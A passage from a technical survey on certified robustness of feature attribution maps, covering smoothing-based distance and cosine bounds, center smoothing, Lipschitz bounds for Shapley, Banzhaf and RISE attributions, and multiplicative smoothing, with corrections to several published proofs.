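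On ResNet-101, the certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the neurons, while ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70%, measured on the same images used to find the circuits. The certified circuits were also more accurate on other datasets, for instance 94% against 60% on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. However, the accuracy measure runs each class's circuit only on images labelled with that class, so a circuit that always answered with its own class would score 100%. The circuits scored 98% on ImageNet-O, whose objects do not belong to any of the network's classes, so high scores may partly reflect a bias towards the circuit's own class. The reduction in size is easier to interpret. In the language model GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones on the original tasks with 38% to 75% fewer connections.

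In the language experiments, the reported radii reach 59 edits for a set of 100 prompts. The certifier obtains this radius by deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves one prompt on average and none in 37% of the runs. A component can then pass the threshold only if the discovery algorithm also includes it when given no examples. Redrawing the empty sets would avoid this, but it would invalidate the radius. For example, with redrawing, an algorithm that includes a component unless one of 59 new prompts survives would include it in 100% of runs on the original set, but in only 29% after those prompts replaced 59 of the old ones. For images, the same radius with only 50 examples would cover replacing the whole set with pictures of something else. Accuracy was noticeably worse in that setting, but with 1,000 images per class, the certified circuits beat the ordinary ones on every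 dataset at a radius of 59.

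## Bounding the distance and angle between whole smoothed maps

Distance and cosine similarity depend on the feature scores, not just on their ranking as top-k and pixel certificates do. Both can be certified by bounding how far the smoothed map can move as a vector. This bound is easy to prove and simple to convert into a bound on the angle, but the published certificate for cosine similarity gets the conversion wrong.

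### How far the average can move

Let $g$ be a base map whose $\ell_2$ norm, or length, never exceeds $M$, and let $\bar g(x)=\mathbb E[g(x+\epsilon)]$ be its average over Gaussian noise. Take a perturbation $\delta$ of length $\rho$ and any unit vector $u$. With $\mu_x$ again the noise density centred at $x$,

$$u^\top\big(\bar g(x+\delta)-\bar g(x)\big)=\int u^\top g(z)\,\big(\mu_{x+\delta}(z)-\mu_x(z)\big)\,dz\;\le\;M\int|\mu_{x+\delta}-\mu_x| .$$

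The two densities are equal on the plane halfway between their centres. Each has a share $\Phi(\rho/2\sigma)$ of its mass on its own side of the plane and the rest on the other, so the last integral is $2(2\Phi(\rho/2\sigma)-1)$. Choosing $u$ in the direction of the shift gives

$$\|\bar g(x+\delta)-\bar g(x)\|_2\;\le\;2M\Big(2\Phi\Big(\frac{\rho}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\Big)\;\le\;M\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{\rho}{\sigma}.$$

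*RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) proved this bound for image search, where a network turns each picture into a vector and the search returns the picture with the nearest vector. It also showed that the first inequality is tight, since a one-dimensional map that equals $M$ for positive inputs and $-M$ for negative ones attains equality. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) also extends the Lipschitz bound from single scores to vectors.

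With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\rho=0.1$, the smoothed map moves by at most $0.317M$. If the scores are never negative, as in most heatmaps, the bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$, because two non-negative vectors are never more than 90° apart.

An earlier paper, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021), states a smaller Lipschitz constant for SmoothGrad, $M/(2\sigma)$, where $M$ is the largest gradient norm. This constant is too small. The proof equates the integral of $|\mu_{x+\delta}-\mu_x|$ with the total variation distance, but the integral is twice that distance. The function $f(x)=|x|$ is a counterexample, with gradient $\pm1$ and therefore $M=1$. Its smoothed gradient is $2\Phi(x/\sigma)-1$, which has slope $0.80/\sigma$ at zero, more than the claimed $0.5/\sigma$.

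Agarwal and colleagues also prove a result about LIME that this mistake doesn't affect. LIME is an attribution method that fits a simple model, usually linear, to the network's outputs on perturbed copies of the input. If the copies have Gaussian noise and equal weight, the fitted coefficients converge to the SmoothGrad map as the number of copies grows. Any bound on SmoothGrad therefore applies to this version of LIME too.

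### Where M comes from

The proof doesn't use a Lipschitz constant of the network, but for some maps $M$ depends on one. The largest gradient norm over all inputs is the network's Lipschitz constant, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Integrated gradients multiply averaged gradients by differences between pixel values, so the usual way of bounding them needs the same constant.

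An alternative uses a bound on the network's output. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) shows that if $|f|<F$ everywhere, SmoothGrad has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2F/\sigma^2$. For a class probability, which lies between 0 and 1, a direct calculation gives a bound of about $0.48/\sigma^2$. The second derivative of the smoothed output in any direction is the average of $f\cdot(t^2-1)/\sigma^2$, where $t$ is the noise in that direction in standard deviations. This average is largest when $f$ is 1 for $|t|>1$ and 0 otherwise.

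A simpler remedy is to scale each noisy copy's map to length 1 before averaging, which sets $M=1$ for any network. This does less harm than Levine and colleagues' method of dividing by the largest score, because the certificate concerns the whole vector and doesn't require any single score to be large.

After this scaling, the length of the smoothed map has a useful meaning. Its square is the average cosine similarity between the maps of two independent noisy copies:

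$$\|\bar g(x)\|_2^2=\mathbb E\big[g(x+\epsilon)^\top g(x+\epsilon')\big].$$

The average has a length close to 1 when the noisy maps mostly point in similar directions, and is short when they point in unrelated directions and cancel.

Sampling adds an error, as in the earlier certificates. The formula of Wu and colleagues for the error of an average over $q$ copies grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. For an ImageNet-sized map, 8,192 copies and a 5% risk, it gives $0.070M$. A bound without the dimension is also possible. The expected error is at most $M/\sqrt q$, and replacing one copy changes the error by at most $2M/q$, so McDiarmid's inequality limits it to

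$$e=\frac{M\big(1+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}\big)}{\sqrt q}$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For the same numbers, $e\approx0.038M$.

### From a shift to an angle

Suppose the smoothed map can move by at most $a$. The new map then lies in a ball of radius $a$ around the old one. Seen from the origin, the direction furthest from the old map is the one that just touches this ball. The line from the origin to the point of contact is perpendicular to the ball's radius there, so the sine of the angle is $a/\|\bar g\|_2$ and the smallest possible cosine is

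$$\sqrt{1-\frac{a^2}{\|\bar g\|_2^2}}\qquad\text{for }a<\|\bar g\|_2 .$$

If $a\ge\|\bar g\|_2$, the ball contains the origin and there is no positive bound.

In the worst case, the shift leans back towards the origin rather than being perpendicular to the original map. For $\bar g=(1,0)$ and $a=0.5$, a perpendicular shift gives $(1,\,0.5)$, whose cosine with $\bar g$ is $1/\sqrt{1.25}\approx0.894$. The shift $(-0.25,\,0.433)$ has the same length but also shortens the map, so it turns it further, giving $(0.75,\,0.433)$ with a cosine of 0.866.

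The guaranteed cosine depends strongly on the length of the smoothed map. With $\sigma=0.25$, $\rho=0.025$ and maps scaled to length 1, $a$ is 0.080. If two noisy maps have an average cosine of 0.25, the smoothed map has length 0.5 and the guaranteed cosine is 0.987. If their average cosine is 0.01, the length is 0.1 and the guaranteed cosine drops to 0.60. With 8,192 copies, the sampling error $e$ has to be added to $a$, which lowers the guaranteed cosine to 0.972 in the first case and leaves no guarantee in the second.

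For larger perturbations, another argument can give a stronger result. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, study image encoders, which turn a picture into a feature vector of length 1. They apply the Gaussian lemma to the component of this vector in one fixed direction, the features of the clean image. The same steps work for attribution maps with the direction of $\bar g(x)$. In that direction, the noisy maps' components lie between $-M$ and $M$ and average $\|\bar g\|_2$. Since the new smoothed map is no longer than $M$, its cosine with the old one is at least

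$$2\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{1+\|\bar g\|_2/M}{2}\Big)-\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

whenever this is positive. For a smoothed map of length $0.9M$, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Perturbation | Cosine from the shift | Cosine from one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 0.5σ | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1.0σ | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 1.5σ | none | 0.12 |

Both bounds are valid, so a certifier can report the larger. The second never exceeds $\|\bar g\|_2/M$, even for a tiny perturbation, so it is a poor choice for noisy maps.

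Xia and colleagues show how much the noisy vectors' agreement matters. With $\sigma=0.5$ and 10,000 noisy copies, they could guarantee a cosine of 0.5 for the encoder CLIP up to an average radius of 0.101. Adding a denoiser before CLIP and a small network after it, both trained to make noisy features resemble clean ones, raised the average radius to 0.455. The guarantee was still far weaker than the robustness observed under attack. At a perturbation of 0.75, fewer than 1% of images had a certified cosine above 0.5, but under the stronger of two attacks, 98% of the images tested stayed above 0.5 even at a perturbation of 2. These results are for features, and gradients may agree less well under noise.

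### Averaging over a ball

Wang and Kong (2024) proposed a cosine certificate specifically for attribution maps in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*. Their earlier bound, in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst Case Attribution Deviations* (2023), required the network to be locally linear, and they wanted one that would hold for any network. They draw the smoothing noise uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ instead of from a Gaussian.

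The averages at $x$ and at $x+\delta$ are then averages over two balls whose centres are $\rho$ apart. Where the balls overlap, both averages include the same values of $g$, so this part cancels in the difference. Let $V_S$ be the volume of one ball and $V_U$ the volume that belongs to exactly one of the two. The shift is then at most

$$a=M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S}.$$

This step is correct. The theorem then states that the cosine is at least

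$$T=\frac{\|\bar g\|_2}{\sqrt{\|\bar g\|_2^2+a^2}},$$

which is the cosine for a perpendicular shift. In the example above it gives 0.894, although a tilted shift reaches 0.866.

No condition in the appendix rules out a tilted shift. Wang and Kong describe the shift by its length $a$ and its angle $\theta$ to the original map, then minimise the cosine between the original and shifted maps over $\theta$. The derivative with respect to $\theta$ is proportional to $\sin\theta\,(\|\bar g\|_2\cos\theta+a)$. Setting the bracket to zero gives $\cos\theta=-a/\|\bar g\|_2$, which is the tilted shift, but the proof continues with $\cos\theta=0$.

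The error is small when $a$ is small, but when $a$ exceeds $\|\bar g\|_2$, the theorem gives a positive bound on the cosine where no positive bound holds. Suppose the balls overlap by 5%, and let the base map be a vector $v$ of length $M$ everywhere in the first ball and $-v$ in the rest of the second. The average over the first ball is $v$, and the average over the second is $0.05v-0.95v=-0.9v$. The cosine between them is therefore $-1$, although the theorem guarantees at least 0.47.

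The corrected formula gives a positive bound only if the balls overlap by more than half. A positive bound requires $a<\|\bar g\|_2$, and because the average $\bar g$ cannot be longer than $M$, this requires $V_U<V_S$. The ratio $V_U/V_S$ is twice the share that does not overlap, so that share must be less than half.

In high dimensions, balls overlap far less than a drawing of two circles suggests. Almost all of a ball's volume lies close to the plane through its centre, whichever way the plane faces. A random point in a ball of radius $r$ has a distance from this plane that is nearly normal, with standard deviation $r/\sqrt d$. The share of overlap is therefore about

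$$2\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\rho\sqrt d}{2r}\right).$$

The most favourable pair that Wang and Kong tested was $r=3.5$ and $\rho=0.5$. With this pair, the overlap is about 5% for MNIST, where $d=784$, and less than $10^{-160}$ for ImageNet.

Inserting this overlap into the formula for $a$ gives $2M(2\Phi(\rho\sqrt d/2r)-1)$, which is the Gaussian bound with $\sigma=r/\sqrt d$. The ball therefore offers no advantage over Gaussian noise, and its radius is a misleading measure of the amount of noise. On ImageNet, a radius of 3.5 means a standard deviation of 0.009 per colour value, or about two grey levels, so a perturbation of length 0.5 is 55 standard deviations long.

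### What the reported bounds can mean

Wang and Kong's bounds for integrated gradients range from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST, for three networks and perturbations of 0.5 and 1.0. On ImageNet they range from 0.17 to 0.30, for perturbations between 0.5 and 2.0. All these settings have far less than 50% overlap, so the corrected formula gives no positive bound for any of them.

The highest figures are inconsistent with the published formula. Since $\|\bar g\|_2\le M$, $T$ can be at most about 0.46 when the overlap is 5%. At this setting, the paper reports 0.51 for an ordinary network and 0.59 and 0.64 for two networks trained to have stable attribution maps. A value of 0.64 requires $M\approx0.63\,\|\bar g\|_2$. But an average cannot be longer than the longest vector in it, so the $M$ used for this figure was not an upper bound on the norm of the base map.

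The paper does not state which $M$ it used. It calls integrated gradients well bounded because of completeness, but completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. The vector can still be long when positive and negative scores cancel. For example, scores of 10 and $-9.5$ sum to 0.5 but form a vector of length 13.8.

The ImageNet results also seem inconsistent with the formula. With practically no overlap, $V_U/V_S$ is 2 for every pair tested, and the smoothed map at the clean image does not depend on the perturbation size, so the bound for a given radius should be the same at every perturbation size. But at $r=3.5$, the reported bound falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and then 0.20 as the perturbation grows from 0.5 to 1.0 and 2.0. Perhaps $M$ or the set of images changed between the rows.

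Wang and Kong also report how large the ball must be for a given guarantee. For a cosine of 0.9 on ImageNet and a perturbation of 0.5, they give a radius of about 75. The corrected formula requires at least 350, even if all the noisy maps are identical. A radius of 350 amounts to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 on pixel values from 0 to 1, which would leave hardly any of the picture.

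As a check, each MNIST image was attacked 20 times, for 200,000 attacked images per setting, and no cosine similarity fell below the reported bound. This indicates that the maps are fairly stable, but it doesn't show that the theorem is correct. The paper also calls the bound tight because the gaps between the bound and the attack results were small on CIFAR-10, but the plot shows only the 200 images with the smallest gaps out of 10,000.

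The direct measurements do not depend on the theorem. The CIFAR-10 experiment compared integrated gradients with a version smoothed over a ball of radius 0.5, with both under attack. For an ordinary network, smoothing raised the top-k overlap from 47% to 53% and Kendall's rank correlation from 0.17 to 0.38. For the network trained with the method of *Robust Attribution Regularization*, smoothing lowered the overlap from 71% to 67%. On ImageNet, the smoothed maps scored about the same as the originals in the Grid Pointing Game, 0.41 against 0.40.

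### Center smoothing

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs and returns its centre, rather than the average of the outputs. The outputs can be images, sets or anything else with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

The proof uses the Gaussian lemma once. Let $\bar c(x)$ be the centre for the clean input, and choose $R$ so that the ball of radius $R$ around it contains more than a share $\Phi(\rho/\sigma)$ of the noisy outputs. Landing in this ball is a yes-or-no event, so after any perturbation of length $\rho$ the ball still contains more than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\Phi(\rho/\sigma))-\rho/\sigma)=1/2$ of them. The smallest ball for the perturbed input therefore has a radius of at most $R$, and it contains at least half of the outputs as well. Two balls that together hold more than 100% must share a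 point, so their centres are at most $2R$ apart:

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(\bar c(x),\,\bar c(x+\delta)\big)\le2R .$$

Finding the smallest ball is hard in general, so Kumar and Goldstein pick the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the bound to $3R$. They typically use 10,000 samples to find the centre and a million to estimate $R$. For a face detector, they guaranteed that the box around a face would have an intersection over union of at least 80% with the original box for perturbations up to 0.5.

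Center smoothing needs no $M$, because a distant outlier does not move the ball. Suppose 99% of the noisy gradient maps have length 1 and nearly the same direction, while 1% are a hundred times as long. With $M=100$, the bound for averages is useless at $\rho=0.1\sigma$, since it allows a shift of 8 when most maps have length 1. In center smoothing, the ball only has to contain 54% of the maps, so $R$ is tiny.

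The comparison reverses when all the maps are noisy. If maps of length 1 have an average cosine of 0.25 between any two, their average has length 0.5, so a typical map is about 60° from the direction of the average. A ball that holds half of the maps has a radius of roughly 60°, so $2R$ is 120° even for a negligible perturbation. Averaging cancels the noise and guarantees a cosine of 0.987 at $\rho=0.1\sigma$, as calculated above.

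Wang and Kong tried center smoothing on smoothed gradient maps for MNIST, with the noise set equal to the perturbation size. The bound on one minus the cosine was 1.21 for a perturbation of 0.1 and rose to 2.00 at 0.5, so it never guaranteed a positive cosine. The bound for averages would also have been weak here, because it allows a shift of $0.77M$ at $\rho=\sigma$. For noisy maps of equal length, the cosine between two of them would have to average above 0.59 to give any guarantee on the angle.

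Center smoothing can also certify top-k overlap, since the share of top features that differ between two maps obeys the triangle inequality. With the $3R$ version, the guaranteed overlap is above zero only if the chosen map shares more than two thirds of its top features with most of the noisy maps. When $\rho=\sigma$, it must share that many with about 84% of the noisy maps.

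## Lipschitz bounds for methods that remove features

Gradient maps need smoothing because a network's gradient can jump. Methods that remove features instead compute scores from the model's outputs when different parts of the input are hidden. If the output changes slowly with the input, so do the scores. In the earlier example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the gradient drops from 1 to 0 as $x$ moves from 0.99 to 1.01, while the Shapley value with baseline 0, $f(x)-f(0)$, only rises from 0.99 to 1.

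Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a Lipschitz bound for a whole family of methods that remove features. The bound applies to the base map, requires no noise and holds for perturbations of any size. But it requires a Lipschitz constant for the model and is usually very loose.

### Hiding features and combining the outputs

As before, $f_S$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are visible. To compute it, the method fills the hidden features with values $z$ from some distribution $q$ and averages the model's outputs:

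$$f_S(x)=\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\big[f(x_S,z)\big].$$

Lin and colleagues consider three ways to choose $q$. Baseline removal always inserts the same values, such as black pixels. Marginal removal inserts values from randomly chosen examples in the data. Conditional removal inserts values from the data that plausibly go with the visible features. If half of a face is hidden, baseline removal makes it black, marginal removal pastes in the same region of random photographs, and conditional removal fills in a plausible other half.

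The method then combines the outputs for different sets $S$ into one score per feature. In each case below, the score is a weighted sum of outputs.

| Method | Score of feature $i$ | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (Occlusion) | Drop in output when only $i$ is hidden | 2 |
| Shapley | Change when $i$ arrives, averaged over all orders of arrival | 2 |
| Banzhaf | Change when $i$ arrives, averaged equally over all sets of other features | 2 |
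| RISE | Average output over all sets that contain $i$ | 1 |

LIME also belongs to this family when it hides features, because the coefficients of a least-squares fit are weighted sums of the outputs. With suitable settings, it reproduces leave-one-out, Shapley or Banzhaf values. For other settings, the weights are hard to write down, and the theorem gives no factor for them.

### From the model's Lipschitz constant to the map's

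Suppose the model has Lipschitz constant $L$, and let $\delta$ be the perturbation. Under baseline and marginal removal, the inserted values do not depend on the input. Each completed input therefore changes only in its visible features, and the model's output on it changes by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The same bound holds for $f_S$, the average of these outputs.

A Shapley, Banzhaf or leave-one-out score has positive weights that add up to 1 and negative weights that add up to $-1$. In the worst case, the outputs with positive weights all rise and the others all fall, so the score changes by $2L\|\delta\|_2$. A RISE score has no negative weights and changes by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. If all $d$ scores change by the maximum, the Euclidean length of the total change is $\sqrt d$ times as large. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the map, the theorem is

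$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\;\le\;g(\text{removal})\cdot h(\text{summary})\cdot\|\delta\|_2,$$

$$g=\begin{cases}L&\text{baseline or marginal}\\L+2BM&\text{conditional}\end{cases}\qquad h=\begin{cases}2\sqrt d&\text{Shapley, Banzhaf, leave-one-out}\\\sqrt d&\text{RISE}\end{cases}$$

Here $B$ is the largest absolute output of the model, and $M$ describes how quickly the inserted values change under conditional removal. For images, the features are usually patches rather than pixels, which keeps $d$ small. A companion theorem bounds the change in the attribution map when the model changes instead of the input.

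The theorem assumes exact scores, but software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature sets. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) gives guarantees against this sampling error, not against changes to the input.

### What conditional removal adds

Under conditional removal, a change in the visible features also changes the distribution of values the method inserts for the hidden ones. Lin and colleagues measure this change with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They assume that this distance is at most $M$ times the size of the change in the visible features. Outputs between $-B$ and $B$ can then change by up to a further $2BM\|\delta\|_2$. For a class probability, they set $B=1$, which gives a Lipschitz constant of $L+2M$. Subtracting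 one half from the output first would give $B=\tfrac12$ and hence $L+M$, without altering how much any perturbation changes the output.

If the features are independent, $M=0$ and conditional removal has the same bound as marginal removal. For two standardised Gaussian features with correlation $r$, the formula of Lin and colleagues becomes

$$M=\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1-r^2}} .$$

The formula gives 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9, 5.0 at 0.99 and infinity at 1. In an experiment with perfectly correlated features, the maps changed only moderately, although the theorem gave no finite bound. Lin and colleagues attribute the infinite value to Pinsker's inequality, which they use to derive the formula. But the bound would still be infinite with the exact total variation distance. With perfect correlation, the visible feature determines the hidden one, so each input has a single possible inserted value,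 and the total variation distance between two different inserted values is 1 however close they are.

The distance the inserted values move would be a better measure. In the Gaussian example, when the visible feature changes by $t$, the distribution of the hidden one shifts by $rt$ and keeps its shape. The completed input therefore moves by $t\sqrt{1+r^2}$, and the output changes by at most $L\sqrt{1+r^2}\,t$. So $g$ is never more than $\sqrt2L$, even when the correlation $r$ is 1.

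### A linear model with 100 features

The function $f(x)=0.1x_1+\dots+0.1x_{100}$ has Lipschitz constant $\sqrt{100\times0.01}=1$, the length of its weight vector, so the bound for Shapley values under baseline removal is $1\times2\sqrt{100}=20$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is $0.1(x_i-b_i)$, where $b_i$ is the baseline value. A perturbation $\delta$ therefore changes the attribution map by $0.1\delta$, so the map's true Lipschitz constant is 0.1 and the bound is 200 times too large.

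One reason the bound is loose is that the proof allows the outputs with and without feature $i$ to move in opposite directions. In a linear model, changes to the other features affect both outputs equally and cancel in the difference. Another reason is that $L$ describes a perturbation spread over all the features, whereas each score in a linear model responds only to its own feature.

For Shapley values, the factor $\sqrt d$ is unnecessary even without linearity. Let $c_S$ be the change in $f_S$ under baseline or marginal removal. It is at most $L\|\delta_S\|_2$, where $\delta_S$ is the visible part of the perturbation. To bound the change in the map, project it onto any unit vector $w$. The sets of size $s<d$ contribute the average of

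$$c_S\times\big(\text{mean of }w\text{ inside }S-\text{mean of }w\text{ outside }S\big).$$

Over all sets of size $s$, the average of $c_S^2$ is at most $L^2\|\delta\|_2^2\,s/d$, and the average of the squared bracket is at most $d/(s(d-1)(d-s))$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the contribution is at most $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt{(d-1)(d-s)}$. The full set adds at most $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt d$, and the empty set adds nothing. The total is

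$$L\|\delta\|_2\left(\frac1{\sqrt{d-1}}\sum_{j=1}^{d-1}\frac1{\sqrt j}+\frac1{\sqrt d}\right)<2L\|\delta\|_2$$

for any number of features above one. A similar calculation gives $\sqrt2L$ for Banzhaf values.

The factor of $\sqrt d$ cannot be removed from the bound for leave-one-out. Hiding a feature can move the input far away, to where the model behaves quite differently. A perturbation can then raise the output for the full input and lower each of the $d$ outputs with one feature hidden, so that every score rises by almost $2L\|\delta\|_2$. Lin and colleagues find that Banzhaf values are more robust than leave-one-out when measured by another matrix norm, but their theorem does not use that norm.

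The constants for the linear model are as follows, with a baseline of zero.

| Method | Bound in the theorem | Sharper bound | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 20 | – | 0.1 |
| Shapley | 20 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Banzhaf | 20 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| RISE | 10 | – | 5.05 |

RISE has the smallest bound in the theorem and by far the largest true constant. Its score for feature $i$ is $0.1x_i$ plus half the contribution of all the other features, since each is visible in half of the sets. Each score therefore adds up effects from all the features, and increasing every feature raises every score. The ranking does not change, so a normalised heatmap might look the same, but the Euclidean distance between the two maps is large.

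### Weight decay and measured stability

The theorem suggests that a model with a smaller Lipschitz constant should have more stable maps. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, tends to reduce this constant, because the constant is at most the product of the norms of the network's layers. In 2023, Lin and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of weight decay and compared their maps before and after random perturbations.

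The smallest dataset described 4,898 white wines by 11 chemical measurements, few enough to compute Shapley values from all 2,048 feature sets. For MNIST's handwritten digits, Shapley values were estimated by hiding patches of 4 × 4 pixels in 10,000 random sets. On both datasets, more weight decay led to smaller changes in the Shapley values for every removal method tested and every perturbation length from 0.1 to 2. The trend was similar for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ten ImageNet classes. Weight decay barely reduced accuracy on the first three datasets, but strong weight decay lowered it on the ImageNet classes.

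On the wine and MNIST data, correlations between the maps also improved, including rank correlations, which ignore scale. This evidence helps because smaller distances alone could reflect smaller scores, since a model with less extreme outputs has smaller Shapley values. The perturbations were random, so the results show greater stability against noise but not necessarily against an attack.

Lin and colleagues call their bounds "in many cases overly conservative" because the bounds rely on global properties of the model. The constant $L$ must hold everywhere, including far from any realistic input. They suggest bounds for particular regions and perturbation sizes instead. Bounding the change in gradient maps requires a stronger property, a Lipschitz constant for the gradient itself.

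### A version that allows exceptions

A single steep region can make $L$ enormous even if the model is almost flat elsewhere. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, therefore allow exceptions. They draw pairs of inputs from the data, keep those at most $r$ apart, and require the Lipschitz condition for only a share $1-\alpha$ of them:

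$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\;\big|\;\|x-x'\|\le r\,\big]\ge1-\alpha .$$

They define the astuteness of an attribution method in the same way, as the share of pairs of nearby inputs whose maps differ by at most $\lambda\|x-x'\|$. For leave-one-out methods, they prove that astuteness is at least $1-\alpha$ when $\lambda=2d^{1/p}L$, where $p$ is the order of the norm. For Shapley values, it is at least $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ if the data rarely contain exact zeros. For RISE, they prove a result only for $\alpha=0$, with $\lambda=d^{1/p}L$. In the Euclidean norm, these are the same factors as in Lin and colleagues' theorem.

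The theorems for leave-one-out and Shapley values have a gap. Their condition covers only complete inputs from the data, but the scores also depend on inputs with features set to zero. The leave-one-out proof has to bound both the change in $f(x)$ and the change in the output when a feature is set to zero. It assumes "without loss of generality" that the change in $f(x)$ is larger, but the condition covers only $f(x)$, so the two changes are not interchangeable.

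Suppose two independent features are uniform between 1 and 2, and the model returns 0 for every such input. When the first feature is set to zero, the model returns 1 if the second is above 1.5, and 0 otherwise. The model is constant on the data, so the condition holds for every positive $L$ with $\alpha=0$. But the leave-one-out score of the first feature is $-1$ or 0 depending on the second. If $r$ is large enough to include all pairs, half of them have scores that differ by 1, far more than a small $L$ allows. The guaranteed astuteness is therefore 100%, but the true astuteness is 50%. The Shapley maps of these pairs differ by about 0.71, so the Shapley guarantee also fails, although the data contain no zeros. All three theorems are correct if the Lipschitz condition also holds, without exceptions, for inputs with hidden features.

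In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the measured astuteness was always above the predicted minimum. For Shapley values and a two-layer network on MNIST, the measured astuteness averaged 0.994 over a range of $\lambda$, and the predicted minimum averaged 0.553. The radius $r$ was the median distance between two training points, so half of all pairs counted as near each other. The experiments therefore tested whether moderately similar inputs have similar maps, and did not search for the worst imperceptible change.

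Khan and colleagues also limited the Lipschitz constant directly during training, and astuteness rose for all three types of method. A weak limit lowered MNIST test accuracy from 97.6% to 96.9%, and a strong one lowered it to 80.9%. RISE was consistently less astute than the other two methods on the datasets where they compared the three, even though its theoretical factor is the smallest. The common shift of all scores in the linear example may partly explain this.

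A popular form of LIME for tabular data, which sorts feature values into bins before fitting, has no Lipschitz guarantee for any model. Two inputs on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different maps, however close they are.

### Stability of the prediction when features are added

"Stability" in this literature can also mean that a classifier's prediction stays the same when more features are revealed alongside those an attribution method selected. Suppose the method selects the most important quarter of an image, and the classifier still predicts goldfish with everything else blacked out. If revealing one more patch changes the prediction to axolotl, the selected quarter is a poor explanation. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) guarantees that the prediction will not change for up to a certain number of added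 patches.

Their guarantee covers a fixed image and a fixed set of selected features, and only the other visible features vary. It therefore does not limit how far the attribution map moves when the image is perturbed. If a picture shows two goldfish, either may be enough for the prediction, whatever else becomes visible. An attribution method could then switch its entire selection from one fish to the other after a tiny perturbation of the image, even though both explanations have a perfect guarantee.

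Xue and colleagues call an explanation incrementally stable with radius $r$ if adding up to $r$ features to the selected ones never changes the predicted class, and decrementally stable if removing up to $r$ unselected features from the full image never changes it. Checking every case is infeasible for large $r$, so they use a smoothed classifier $\tilde f$, which averages the original classifier's class probabilities over random masks that keep each feature visible with probability $\lambda$.

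Now add $r$ features to the input of $\tilde f$. An added feature can affect the output only under masks that leave it visible, which have probability $\lambda$. The probability that a mask leaves at least one of the $r$ features visible is at most $\lambda r$. Under all other masks nothing changes. Since class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, each smoothed probability changes by at most $\lambda r$. The leading class can lose this much and the runner-up can gain it, so the prediction is safe while $2\lambda r$ is below the gap between them:

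$$r_{\text{cert}}=\frac{\tilde f_{\text{first}}-\tilde f_{\text{second}}}{2\lambda}.$$

With smoothed probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the radius is 1.4 at $\lambda=1/4$, which guarantees stability to one added patch, and 2.8 at $\lambda=1/8$, which guarantees it for two. Since the gap between the probabilities cannot exceed 1, the radius is at most $1/(2\lambda)$. A guarantee for even one patch therefore requires $\lambda\le1/2$, which means hiding at least half of the image on average.

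Multiplicative Smoothing (MuS) is named for multiplying a mask by a random mask, which can only hide more features. Gaussian noise would not work here because adding it to a mask turns some of the zeros into other numbers, which partly reveals features that should be hidden.

### Exact evaluation with 64 masks

Hiding each of 64 patches independently would require $2^{64}$ masks for an exact average. The proof depends only on the probability that each single patch is visible, so the patches need not be hidden independently. Xue and colleagues therefore hide them in a dependent way that requires only $q$ masks, typically 64.

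The masks can be pictured as a window turning around a dial with $q$ equally spaced positions. Each patch has a fixed position, chosen in advance, and is visible when the window covers it. The window spans a fraction $\lambda$ of the dial, and turning it through all $q$ steps produces $q$ masks. With $q=64$ and $\lambda=1/4$, every patch is visible in exactly 16 of them. The smoothed classifier is defined as the average over these 64 masks, so there is no sampling error and the guarantee is certain.

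Dependence between the patches reduces the certified radius. With independent patches, the probability that at least one of $r$ added patches is visible is $1-(1-\lambda)^r$, which is less than $\lambda r$ for $r>1$. At $\lambda=1/8$ and a gap of 0.85, independence would increase the certified radius from three patches to four, but it would require estimating the gap from random masks.

In 2023, Xue and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet images, each divided into 64 patches of 28 × 28 pixels. They first fine-tuned each classifier on images with random patches hidden. With a vision transformer and the top quarter of patches by estimated Shapley value, the guarantees were larger for decremental stability than for incremental stability. The decremental test starts from the full image, so the classifier sees more of it and is more confident.

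An attack on 250 images often had to alter up to half of the 64 patches to change the prediction, while the certificate at $\lambda=1/8$ cannot cover more than 4. Xue and colleagues conclude that their analysis is quite conservative. Heavy masking also lowers accuracy, much more for ResNet-50 than for the vision transformer or the language model RoBERTa. Among attribution methods, Shapley values tended to need the fewest features for a stable explanation and plain gradients the most, but the differences were often small.

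### Soft stability

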